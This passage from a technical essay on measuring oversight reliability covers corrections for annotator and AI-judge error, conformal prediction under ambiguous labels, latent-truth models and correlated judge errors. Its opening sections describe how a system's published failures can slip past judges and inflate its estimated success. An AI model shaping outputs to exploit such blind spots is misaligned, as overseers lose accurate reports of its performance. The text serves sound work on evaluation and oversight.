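The estimate is too high if the judge misses more of this agent's failures than it missed in the calibration sample, unless extra false alarms make up the difference.

Suppose that 80% of a system's published claims are true. On a general sample, annotators marked 20% of false claims as true and 5% of true claims as false. The system has filtered out the false claims that are easy to spot, so annotators mark 70% of the false claims it publishes as true. They therefore record 90% of all its published claims as true. Correcting this figure with the error rates from the general sample gives (0.90 − 0.20)/0.75, or 93%, which increases the overestimate from 10 points to 13.

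The bias can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose both are evaluated with the same calibration rates. One succeeds 80% of the time, and its estimate is correct because its failures are typical of the calibration sample. The other succeeds 70% of the time, but the judge misses 70% of its failures, so its estimated success rate is 90% and it ranks first.

Ameur and colleagues tested this with four simulated agents and repeated the experiment 250 times. They gave the standard correction the exact average error rates for the calibration sample, so errors in measuring those rates couldn't explain its failures. Its largest bias was 24.5 percentage points. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly. A correction that used the judge's true error rates for each type of trajectory had an average error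 of 1.8 points, compared with 16.8 for the standard correction, and its intervals contained the true rate 93.9% of the time.

The benchmark is partly synthetic, so it shows how badly the correction can fail but is weak evidence of how often it does. For evidence from real agents, Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' trajectories with expert labels. Three AI judges recognised 84%, 88% and 88% of real successes (their sensitivity) on the shortest third of trajectories, but 18%, 36% and 48% on the longest third, which includes those that hit a length limit. These figures compare AI judges with expert labels, so they don't measure how human annotators' errors vary, and they don't establish that length itself caused the drop. Missed successes also make an agent look worse than it is, whereas the main danger for oversight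 is missed failures.

More votes from the same judge won't reliably fix this. If the judge catches a certain kind of failure only 30% of the time, a majority vote of three independent runs catches it about 22% of the time.

Measuring error rates separately for each type of case helps, but it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 types by length, kind of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each type. With 600 calibration labels, the types that met this requirement covered only 21% of the target cases. With 4,800, they covered 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Sorting claims by persuasiveness is also harder than sorting trajectories by length.

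### Reporting a range

When error rates are unknown for some types of case, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for the overall success rate. The engineer corrects the cases with known error rates and allows the success rate on the rest to be anything from 0% to 100%. In their example, successes among the cases with known error rates make up 44.5% of all cases, and another 20% of cases have unknown error rates, so the overall success rate must be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short trajectories to every case gave 43.1%, below the interval.

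If m and f are known only within ranges, the miss-rate formula also gives an interval. Suppose annotators record 10% of a large sample of published claims as false. An expert audit of claims *like those the system publishes* puts m between 30% and 70% and f between 1% and 4%. The true share of false claims is lowest when m is low and f is high, and highest in the opposite case:

- lowest: (0.10 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.04) ≈ 9%
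- highest: (0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.70 − 0.01) ≈ 31%

The engineer can report that between 69% and 91% of published claims are true. If m could be as high as 90%, the upper limit on false claims would be 100%.

With a small sample, the upper limit should use a confidence bound instead of the observed rate. In the earlier example, where 20 of 300 accepted claims were marked false, that bound was just under 10%, so the upper limit on false claims is still about 31%. If the ranges for m and f also hold with 95% confidence, the combined statement holds with at least 90% confidence.

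The engineer can also work backwards from the target. To ensure that at most 10% of published claims are false for every m and f in these ranges, annotators must record no more than

0.01 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.70 − 0.01) = 3.9%

of them as false. But the recorded share can't fall below f, so if f is actually 4%, no system could meet that limit. The engineer would have to narrow the range for m or f, or accept a higher target error rate.

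## Guarantees when competent annotators disagree

The corrections in the last section assume that every case has one true label, but some cases don't. Competent people will disagree about whether a summary is fair to both sides or a joke is offensive, however carefully they judge. The natural target is then a *label distribution*, the share of competent annotators who would choose each label. A coverage guarantee for this target means the prediction set contains a randomly drawn annotator's answer with probability at least 1−α.

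### What a majority vote hides

Most projects reduce several annotations to one label by majority vote before calibration. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on every case. A prediction set containing only the majority label then covers the voted label 100% of the time, but a randomly drawn annotator's label only 70% of the time. An engineer who has only the voted labels sees perfect coverage and can't tell that 30% of the annotations disagreed.

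Accepted verdicts have the same problem. When annotators split 70/30, no single verdict can agree with more than 70% of them, so a system that guarantees 90% agreement with individual annotators would have to abstain every time. In Jung and colleagues' chatbot test, even a judge that matched every majority would have disagreed with about one annotator in ten on the cases their system judged.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, show the problem on simulated data with three overlapping classes, where they know the real probability of each label at every point. They calibrate to a 95% target using the most probable label, which is the one a majority vote of many annotators would pick. The resulting prediction sets contain that label 95% of the time on average, but they contain labels drawn from the real probabilities noticeably less often.

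Confidence scores go wrong in the same way. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of cases, including one where annotators split 70/30. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard method that divides a model's raw scores by one number so that its confidence matches how often it is right. Fitting that number to majority-vote labels cut the average calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against randomly drawn annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. In the 70/30 cases, fitting to majority-vote labels pushes confidence toward 100%, when it should be 70%.

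### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Stutz and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate on labels sampled from the annotators' distribution. With 99 calibration claims and α = 0.1, it works like this:

1. Combine the annotations of each claim into a label distribution. If seven of ten annotators chose "true", the distribution is 70% "true" and 30% "false".
2. Draw m labels for each claim from its distribution. With m = 10, this claim gets about seven "true" labels and three "false" ones.
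3. Compute the score of every sampled label, which gives 990 scores.
4. Take the ⌈(1−α)·m·(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, here the 900th.
5. For a new claim, return every label that scores at or below the threshold.

With m = 1 this is ordinary split conformal prediction, and the usual proof gives coverage of at least 1−α for labels drawn from the annotators' distribution. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated their sets on one annotator's label per image, and the sets covered the majority vote more often than required. If the goal is to cover individual annotators' answers, though, the sets were exactly as large as they needed to be.

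With a single sample, the threshold depends on which labels happened to be drawn. Drawing more labels reduces this variation, but the ranking argument no longer holds, because ten scores from one calibration claim and one score from a new claim aren't exchangeable. Stutz and colleagues can then prove only a guarantee of 1−2α, or 80% in the example. Their proof treats each round of sampling as a separate calibration. In each round, a label gets a *p-value*, roughly the share of calibration scores at least as bad as its own, and the method averages these p-values over the rounds. Because the p-values depend on one another, their average can be up to twice as likely as a single p-value to fall below a given level, which is why the guarantee has 2α instead of α.

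In practice, coverage stays close to 1−α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) describes the gap between proved and observed coverage as an open problem. If the cases are independent, the pooled scores come to resemble the scores of new cases as the calibration set grows, however many labels we sample from each case, so coverage approaches 1−α. The difficulty is proving that coverage stays close to 1−α when the calibration set is small.

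Anyone who needs a proof has several options, each with a cost:

- Stutz and colleagues set aside some calibration cases to measure how the averaged p-values really behave. This gives coverage of at least (1−α)(1−δ), where δ is the chance that the measurement misleads, but leaves fewer cases for the threshold.
- An engineer can build a separate prediction set from each round of sampling and return their union. The union contains every label that any one of the sets contains, so it keeps the 1−α guarantee, at the price of larger sets.
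- Gauthier and colleagues replace ranks with *e-values*, which compare a new score with the average calibration score. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so the proof gives the full 1−α. On 857 ambiguous photographs with a 70% target, their sets covered about 90% of labels, while the ordinary Monte Carlo sets covered about 70% and were smaller.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that running the ordinary method at α = 0.15 also guarantees 70% coverage and would cover about 85% in practice. This approach is simpler and wastes less, so the e-value version seems to have little advantage here.

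Tao and colleagues found that one randomly drawn annotation per case calibrated confidence scores as well as the full label distribution did. With a fixed budget, an engineer who only wants the label guarantee should therefore label more cases once each rather than fewer cases several times, as long as annotators are assigned to cases at random. Finding out where people disagree still requires several annotations per case.

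A valid guarantee can still leave out a minority's view in every case. If 92% of annotators hold one view on every case and 8% hold another, sets containing only the majority view cover 92% of individual answers, which exceeds a 90% target. This can happen to any group that makes up less than α of the annotators (here 10%), because the guarantee is an average over cases and annotators.

### The dermatology study

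Stutz and colleagues' main test uses 1,949 cases of skin disease, each with up to six photographs, and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists gave each case a ranked list of plausible conditions, with ties allowed. To turn the lists into a distribution, the researchers gave a condition in first place a weight of 1, in second place 1/2, in third place 1/3, and so on, dividing the weight equally among tied conditions. If one doctor puts eczema first and ties psoriasis and ringworm for second, the weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing by their total gives eczema 67% and the others 17% each. The doctor supplied only an order, so another reasonable weighting rule would give different percentages and a different threshold.

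The coverage target was 73%, chosen to match the classifier, whose top three guesses included the voted condition in 72.6% of cases. Sets calibrated on voted labels covered only 62% of the dermatologists' distribution. Calibrating with ten sampled labels per case raised average coverage over 100 random splits to the target, and increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

The extra conditions can matter a great deal. Stutz and colleagues show cases where the voted-label sets left out conditions that dermatologists had listed, including melanoma. A doctor using these smaller sets would not have seen that some dermatologists suspected cancer.

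### Sets of label distributions

A prediction set of {true, false} doesn't show whether annotators would split evenly or 95 to 5. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) describes a method that instead returns a credal set, which is a set of plausible label distributions. A model predicts each case's distribution, and the score is the distance between this prediction and the distribution the annotators gave. The threshold comes from the usual ranking rule. If the model predicts 75% "true" for a new claim and the threshold is 0.15, the set contains every distribution from 60% to 90% "true". With probability at least 1−α, the credal set contains the distribution that the annotation process would produce.

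That distribution comes from a finite number of votes, so it differs from the one an unlimited supply of annotators would give. To cover the latter, Javanmardi and colleagues need a *bounded-noise condition*. For every case, the score computed from the observed votes must lie within ε of the score computed from the underlying distribution, with probability at least 1−δ. The engineer then calibrates with the stricter error rate

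(α − δ) / (1 − δ)

and adds ε to the threshold. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stricter rate is about 5.3%.

ε is large when there are few votes. For true-or-false claims and independent, randomly drawn annotators, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) for k votes. At δ = 0.05, that is 0.14 for 100 votes and 0.61 for five. With five votes, the set extends more than 61 percentage points to either side of the prediction, so it excludes almost nothing. Javanmardi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing ε and δ is an open problem in general.

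Their simulations suggest that the correction is often unnecessary. They drew 1, 5, 10 or 100 votes per case from known distributions and calibrated on the votes without the correction. The sets still contained the underlying distribution at least 90% of the time in almost every setting, because noise in the votes raises the threshold. Suppose the true split among annotators is 70/30 on every case and the model predicts exactly that. A single vote is treated as a distribution of 100% or 0% "true", which is 0.3 or 0.7 away from the correct prediction.

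| Votes per case | Threshold at α = 0.1 | Range of "true" shares in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | practically 0% to 100% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 40% to 100% |
| 100 | about 0.08 | about 62% to 78% |

So when there are too few annotators, the sets are usually uninformative rather than wrong. Javanmardi and colleagues also tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 annotators who judged whether the first sentence implies the second. Average coverage met the targets in this test, but few oversight projects can afford 100 annotators per case.

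*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) turns such a set back into a list of labels. The list is the smallest one with a probability of at least 1−δ under *every* distribution in the set, where δ is now an error rate the user chooses. If the probability of "true" ranges from 96% to 99% across the set and δ = 0.05, the list is {true}. If it ranges from 60% to 90%, the list includes both labels. The list contains a randomly drawn annotator's label with probability at least (1−δ)(1−α), which is about 90% when δ and α are both 0.05.

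On the dermatology data, with the conditions grouped into low, medium and high risk, the lists reached their targets and were mostly smaller than those from an earlier construction. But in both cases that Caprio and colleagues discuss in detail, the set of distributions was wide enough to include both unanimous agreement on "medium" and serious disagreement. The sets therefore couldn't show whether the cases were ambiguous, which is the main information such sets add to a list of labels.

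Later work builds on these methods but still depends on annotators. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also derives label sets from sets of distributions that are assumed to contain the true one. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) uses Monte Carlo calibration when a dataset has several labels per case and a single label per case otherwise. The software package *probly* (2026) lets researchers test whether credal sets contain the annotators' distribution.

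### When the votes don't reflect real ambiguity

Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee coverage for the true label distribution, because nobody observes labels drawn from it. Their guarantee applies to the labels that experts would assign, combined by the chosen rule. It extends to the true distribution only if the experts' disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the case.

The table describes a hypothetical group of false claims, where the same share of annotators wrongly accepts each one. It shows how often the prediction sets must contain each label to reach 90% coverage of the labels used for calibration.

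| Annotators who are mistaken | Voted labels: sets with "false" | Sampled labels: sets with "false" | Sampled labels: sets with "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at least 90% | at least 90% | no minimum |
| One third | at least 90% | at least 85% | at least 70% |
| Two thirds | no minimum | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| All | no minimum | no minimum | at least 90% |

When a third of annotators are mistaken, Monte Carlo calibration includes their mistake in at least 70% of the sets as though it were a legitimate option, so users would take falsehoods for open questions. Majority voting does better here. But when two thirds are mistaken, Monte Carlo calibration keeps the correct answer in at least 70% of the sets, while majority voting may drop it entirely. This is an advantage on hard claims, where the people who are right may be in the minority. If everyone is mistaken, neither method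 helps, and a set of label distributions would cluster near 100% "true" and show no ambiguity.

Votes can also hide ambiguity that every annotator sees. Suppose ten doctors look at a blurred photograph and each thinks it is 60% likely to show eczema and 40% likely to show psoriasis. If the form allows only one answer, all ten write "eczema", and the label distribution is 100% eczema.

In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) collected expert labels for 1,256 images of galaxies, an average of 4.7 per image including the original catalogue's label. The experts chose between two main types and a hybrid. When an image was too coarse to tell, several experts reported defaulting to the same main type, partly because telescopes detect more galaxies of that type at great distances. Many unclear images therefore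 received nearly unanimous votes. This makes the calibration scores too low and the prediction sets too small, so coverage may have fallen below the target despite the Monte Carlo method. Walls and colleagues couldn't check this because no one can obtain the galaxies' true types.

One proposal is to ask annotators how confident they are and weight their votes accordingly. The dermatologists' ranked lists similarly let a doctor record a second possibility. Either method would help when annotators know they are unsure, but not when they are confidently wrong.

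### Whether value-laden judgements have a single answer

Experts who disagree about a skin lesion or a galaxy are disagreeing about a fact they lack the means to see. It is less clear what a 70/30 split means when annotators judge whether a post is hateful or an answer is respectful.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree because a concept is ambiguous, the distribution of their annotations is the ground truth. It cites research on politeness in which annotators' demographic backgrounds influenced their labels, an effect that is hard to call error. Tao and colleagues cite work showing that models trained on majority labels inherit a bias against minority perspectives. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) goes further in content moderation by computing conformal scores separately for each annotator, so that researchers can see whose judgements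 a model departs from.

The older view treats annotations as noisy measurements of one hidden answer. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) formalises this for true-or-false labels by assuming that each annotator reports the hidden label but flips it at some personal error rate. Annotators with error rates of 10% and 20% would then disagree on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of cases, and in each of those cases one of them would be wrong. This is a sensible model for moderators who apply a detailed written policy, because the policy settles most cases and consistency is part of fairness. There is also a moral argument for the model, which is that prejudice can be widespread, and a method that counts every common opinion as legitimate gives prejudice the same standing as considered judgement.

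Some statisticians would reject the question of whether a set contains the true distribution. Caprio and colleagues note that, in the tradition of Bruno de Finetti, a probability only expresses someone's assessment, so there is no true distribution and no point in guaranteeing that a set contains it.

The case for using label distributions seems stronger when annotators disagree about values, but most value judgements also depend on facts. Whether a post is hateful may depend on what a slang term means, and an annotator who doesn't know the term is mistaken rather than expressing a different value. If instructions settled the factual questions first, the remaining disagreement would be easier to defend as a target. The relabelling studies showed that votes alone don't reliably distinguish factual mistakes from differences in values.

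If the target is the distribution of answers, it also matters which annotators the engineer asks. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on a kind of joke, while the people who will use the system split 40/60. A set containing only the annotators' majority answer covers 70% of the annotators but only 40% of the users, even though no annotator made a mistake.

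## Inferring the true label from several annotators

Many claims do have one true label, even if no single annotator records it reliably. An engineer who collects several labels for each claim can use a *latent-truth model*, which treats the true label as unobserved and estimates it, together with each annotator's error rates, from the pattern of agreement. If annotators make unrelated mistakes and are right more often than not, this gives the engineer the miss and false-alarm rates that the earlier corrections need, without any expert labels. Both conditions can fail on hard claims.

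### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard latent-truth model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate individual error rates in patient records even when nobody knew the patient's true response. For true-or-false claims, the model makes three assumptions:

- Each claim has a hidden true label, and a share θ of the claims are true.
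- Each annotator j has their own confusion matrix, which here comes down to a miss rate m_j and a false-alarm rate f_j. These rates are the same for every claim.
- The annotators' errors are *conditionally independent*: once we know the true label, one annotator's mistake tells us nothing about another's.

A claim's votes v₁, v₂, … could have come from a true claim or a false one, so their probability is

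P(v₁, v₂, …) = θ · ∏ P(v_j | true) + (1−θ) · ∏ P(v_j | false),

where ∏ multiplies over the annotators. Annotator j votes "true" with probability 1−f_j on a true claim and m_j on a false one. Multiplying this expression over all the claims gives the likelihood of the whole table of votes, and the best estimates of θ, m_j and f_j are the values that make it largest.

Finding those values directly is often intractable, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in their tutorial *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. Dawid and Skene's algorithm instead alternates between two easy steps:

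1. *Estimate the labels.* Use the current error rates and Bayes' rule to compute q, the probability that each claim is true. This is the first term of the formula above divided by the sum of both terms.
2. *Estimate the error rates.* Count each claim as a fraction q of a true claim and 1−q of a false one. The new θ is the average q. The new f_j is the sum of q over the claims that annotator j rejected, divided by the sum of q over all claims. The new m_j is the sum of 1−q over the claims that j accepted, divided by the sum of 1−q over all claims.

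Suppose annotators A, B and C each vote on 20 claims. The table shows ten of them. The other ten have the opposite votes, so their probabilities are the same with "true" and "false" exchanged.

| A | B | C | Claims | q after one round | q in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 5 | 99% | 99% |
| false | true | true | 1 | 64% | 28% |
| true | false | true | 2 | 90% | 95% |
| true | true | false | 2 | 90% | 95% |

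The engineer starts from the majority vote. A differs from the majority on one claim in ten, and B and C on two in ten each, so the initial error rates are 10%, 20% and 20%. If the claim that only A rejects is true, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. If it is false, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. With θ at one half, q is 0.064/(0.064 + 0.036), or 64%.

The claim now counts partly as a mistake by B and C, which raises their estimated error rates in the next round and gives A's vote more weight. After four rounds q falls below 50%, and it settles at 28%. By then A's estimated error rates are about 5% and those of B and C are about 28%. The model gives A's label a higher probability than the majority's because A agrees with each of the others on 14 of the 20 claims, while B and C agree with each other on only 12. Twenty claims are too few to trust such a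 reversal in practice. If B and C had also agreed on 14, A's estimated error rates would have been no lower than theirs.

The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a point that small changes can't improve, so the result can depend on the starting values.

### Why three annotators are enough and two are not

It may seem surprising that votes can reveal error rates at all. Ameur and colleagues give a short proof for three AI judges that applies equally to people. Code each vote as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and let

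J_j = 1 − m_j − f_j,

which is how much more often annotator j accepts a true claim than a false one. A perfect annotator has J = 1, and someone who votes at random has J = 0.

Annotator j's vote differs from their own average for two reasons. The claim may be true or false, which moves the vote by J_j times (Y − θ), with Y also coded as 1 or 0, and the annotator makes errors. If the errors are conditionally independent, they cancel out when we compare two annotators, and the covariance of their votes is

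c_jk = v · J_j · J_k, where v = θ(1−θ).

With three annotators there are three such covariances. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third isolates one annotator:

c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃ = v · J₁².

It remains to find v. The average product of all three annotators' deviations, T, equals v(1−2θ)J₁J₂J₃, and so

T² / (c₁₂ · c₁₃ · c₂₃) = (1−2θ)²/v = 1/v − 4.

This gives v, and the sign of T shows whether θ is above or below one half. The remaining quantities follow, because annotator j's average vote is m_j + θJ_j.

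In the example with 20 claims, the covariance is 0.10 between A and B, 0.10 between A and C, and 0.05 between B and C. The table is symmetric, so T = 0, θ = 1/2 and v = 1/4. Then J_A² = (0.10 × 0.10)/(0.25 × 0.05) = 0.8, so J_A is about 0.89 and A's error rates are about 5%, which matches the result of the alternating steps.

Two annotators give us only three numbers, two averages and one covariance, from which to estimate five unknowns. Even if we knew that half the claims were true, a covariance of 0.10 could come from two annotators who are each wrong 18% of the time, or from one who is never wrong and another who is wrong 30% of the time.

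Estimating T accurately takes many labels. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that comparing annotators two at a time can be enough if, for each label, at least one annotator almost never gives it wrongly. The engineer doesn't need to know who these annotators are, and only has to assign the work so that every two annotators label some of the same claims.

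The proof also requires J to be positive for every annotator. If we swap "true" and "false" in all the hidden labels, every J changes sign and θ becomes 1−θ, but the covariances, T and the average votes stay the same. Votes from annotators who are right 40% of the time could therefore equally have come from annotators who are right 60% of the time on claims with the opposite labels. An engineer who assumes that annotators beat chance will choose the 60% interpretation. If the 40% interpretation is correct, the model will tend to mark true claims as false and vice versa.

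### Claims that most annotators get wrong

Majority voting also depends on annotators being right more often than wrong. If three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. If they are each right only 40% of the time, as people may be on persuasive false claims, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. With eleven such annotators, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

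Annotators' average accuracy can hide claims on which majority voting makes the labels worse. Suppose three annotators are each right 90% of the time on easy claims and 40% of the time on hard ones, and one claim in five is hard. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but the majority is right only 84.8% of the time, because voting raises accuracy to 97.2% on the easy claims and lowers it to 35.2% on the hard ones.

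The Dawid–Skene model misses this and also overestimates the annotators' accuracy. Suppose that half of the easy claims and half of the hard claims are true, and that annotators err equally often in both directions. Because mistakes cluster on the hard claims, the annotators agree more often than they would if each had an independent 80% chance of being right on every claim. The extra agreement raises the model's estimate of each annotator's accuracy to 86%. When all three agree, the model assigns a 99.6% probability to their answer being right. On the hard claims, all three agree 28% of the time, and they are wrong in 77% of those cases.

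One remedy is to give each claim its own difficulty. The best-known model of this type is GLAD (short for "generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties"), which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues proposed in 2009. In GLAD, an annotator with ability a gives the right label to a claim with easiness b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−ab)),

where b is always positive. An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when b = 1 and 55% of the time when b = 0.1. However hard the claim, the probability never falls below 50% for someone with positive ability. GLAD therefore has room for confusing claims, on which people guess, but none for misleading ones, on which capable people tend to choose the wrong answer.

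Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues also describe a model that gives each *claim* its own confusion matrix, which can represent misleading claims. This matrix is hard to estimate because each claim receives only a few labels, whereas an annotator may label hundreds of claims. *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) therefore describes a claim's difficulty as much harder to estimate than an annotator's skill. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), it is also unclear whether the annotators' labels determine the parameters of such models at all.

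### Why votes cannot reveal a shared misreading

Suppose three annotators accept a claim, and the model assumes that each is 90% accurate and that their errors are independent. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true is 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.1³), or 99.9%. But if all three misread the same sentence in the same way, their three wrong votes should count as no more evidence than one.

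The votes may not reveal this, as the table shows. Three annotators have voted on 2,000 claims, and the last two columns show different accounts of which claims are true.

| "True" votes | Claims | True claims, if errors are independent | True claims, if 200 are shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 730 | 729 | 529 |
| 2 | 270 | 243 | 243 |
| 1 | 270 | 27 | 27 |
| 0 | 730 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

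On the first account, each annotator has a 10% miss rate and the majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of claims. On the second, the miss rate is 25% and the majority vote is wrong on 12.8%. Both accounts produce the same votes, so the votes alone can't show which is correct. Fitting the Dawid–Skene model will give the first account, and the fit will be perfect. Neither a test of fit nor more votes with the same pattern would reveal a problem.

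Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the general result in one line. If every pattern of votes is equally common among true and false claims, the votes fit any value of θ from 0 to 1. Ruling out this extreme case takes more than a vague belief that annotators are competent. Requiring that true claims receive *at least* as many "true" votes as false claims do doesn't rule it out, because equal numbers satisfy the requirement.

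A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that a 95% confidence interval for θ that is valid under every possible form of dependence must run from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. Suppose the majority of a panel accepts 70% of claims, and we know that it accepts at least 90% of true claims and rejects at least 60% of false ones. Then between 50% and 78% of the claims are true, however the annotators' votes depend on one another. Recording how each annotator voted also helps. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied their method to toxic-text labels from three language models. Their interval was about half as wide when they used each model's votes and known accuracy separately as when they used vote counts.

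### How much AI judges' errors overlap

The best recent measurements of shared errors come from AI judges, whose votes are cheap to collect. A common summary is the number of *effective votes*,

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as that of the actual panel. If ρ = 0 it equals n, and if ρ = 1 it equals 1. As judges are added, it never exceeds 1/ρ.

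Computing ρ requires reference labels, because without them we can't tell which votes are errors. In the table of 2,000 claims, ρ is 0 if errors are independent and about 0.44 if 200 claims are shared misconceptions. The same votes therefore count as three effective votes in the first case and about 1.6 in the second.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 short texts from each of three datasets, for example by whether one sentence implies another, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. On the main dataset, ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 effective votes. On the other two, they were worth 2.4 and 2.5.

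Kohli also simulated judges who had the same error patterns but voted independently, allowing for the difficulty of each text. On the main dataset, the simulated majority was right 94% of the time, while the real majority was right 72% of the time, barely more than the best single judge. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 texts, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

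Better aggregation recovered little of this loss. The table includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

| Correct answers | Main dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
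| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent judges (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene's 0.8-point gain on the third dataset was the best result among the stable methods and closed about 11% of the gap. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on the third dataset. Choosing the best single judge would often have worked better, but that requires knowing which judge is best.

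Some of the shared "errors" on the first three datasets may not be errors. Kohli deliberately included many texts on which people disagreed, and if 51 people out of 100 choose one answer, nine models that choose the other aren't clearly wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges were still worth only 2.7 effective votes on texts where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench.

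Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a milder problem among small open-weight models. They created ten judges by giving each of five models two styles of prompt. On 1,133 RewardBench pairs, ρ was 0.21 and the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 effective votes.

The errors of stronger models overlapped more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each judged 91% to 93% of 400 pairs correctly. But ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 effective votes, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied, but it didn't make the majority vote more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven had 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the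 time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

Hossain and colleagues stress that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. It measures the redundancy of the information, not its quality. An average correlation can also miss the most harmful patterns. When the researchers concentrated errors in a vulnerable subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

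Overlap also affects conclusions about which system is better. In tests on one category of 100 response pairs, a significance test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent found a difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. In 28% of samples, only the test that ignored the overlap found a significant difference. This happened in 22% of samples for factual questions and at most 2% for two other categories, where the differences were presumably clearer.

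None of this measures how much human errors overlap. Kohli estimates that a human panel would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But the estimate draws labels at random from each text's pool of 100 answers and treats the majority answer in that pool as correct, so a misconception that most people share couldn't appear as a shared error. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* often agreed on an answer that contradicted the exam key, which suggests more directly that people's errors coincide too.

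### Methods that allow for shared errors

Several methods try to do better than Dawid–Skene when errors overlap. Each needs information that the votes don't contain.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, assume that the errors of three or more annotators are independent once we know both the true label and observable features of the text, such as its length, style and subject. In effect, they apply the three-annotator argument separately to each kind of text, so error rates can differ between kinds. All the annotators may then make more errors on long, technical texts without violating the assumption. The assumption fails if annotators share a source of error that the features don't capture. With more than three annotators, researchers can detect some failures, because the extra votes may not fit the estimated model. In their validation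 study, the method performed well even though the assumption held only approximately.

The method also requires a rule for deciding which of the two inferred groups is "true". Egami and Shin suggest choosing one annotator and assuming that this person accepts true texts more often than false ones, whatever the features. They call this assumption mild, and it probably is for their examples, such as the tone of political advertisements, but it is much stronger for persuasive claims. The annotators who are right 90% of the time on easy claims and 40% of the time on hard ones violate it on the hard claims. If the features identify the hard claims, the engineer can remove the dependence by analysing them separately, but the rule then makes the model estimate the 40% accuracy as 60% and reverse the labels of those claims.

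Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE: Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable LLM Evaluation*, don't need anyone to list the features. (Bedi and colleagues' medical-summary system has the same name but is unrelated.) They model AI judges' scores as the product of a hidden quality Q and hidden *confounders* C, which are other properties that sway several judges at once, such as length or a confident style. One version works roughly like this:

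1. Estimate how each pair of judges' scores relate once the scores of all the other judges are taken into account.
2. Split these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges and a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges.
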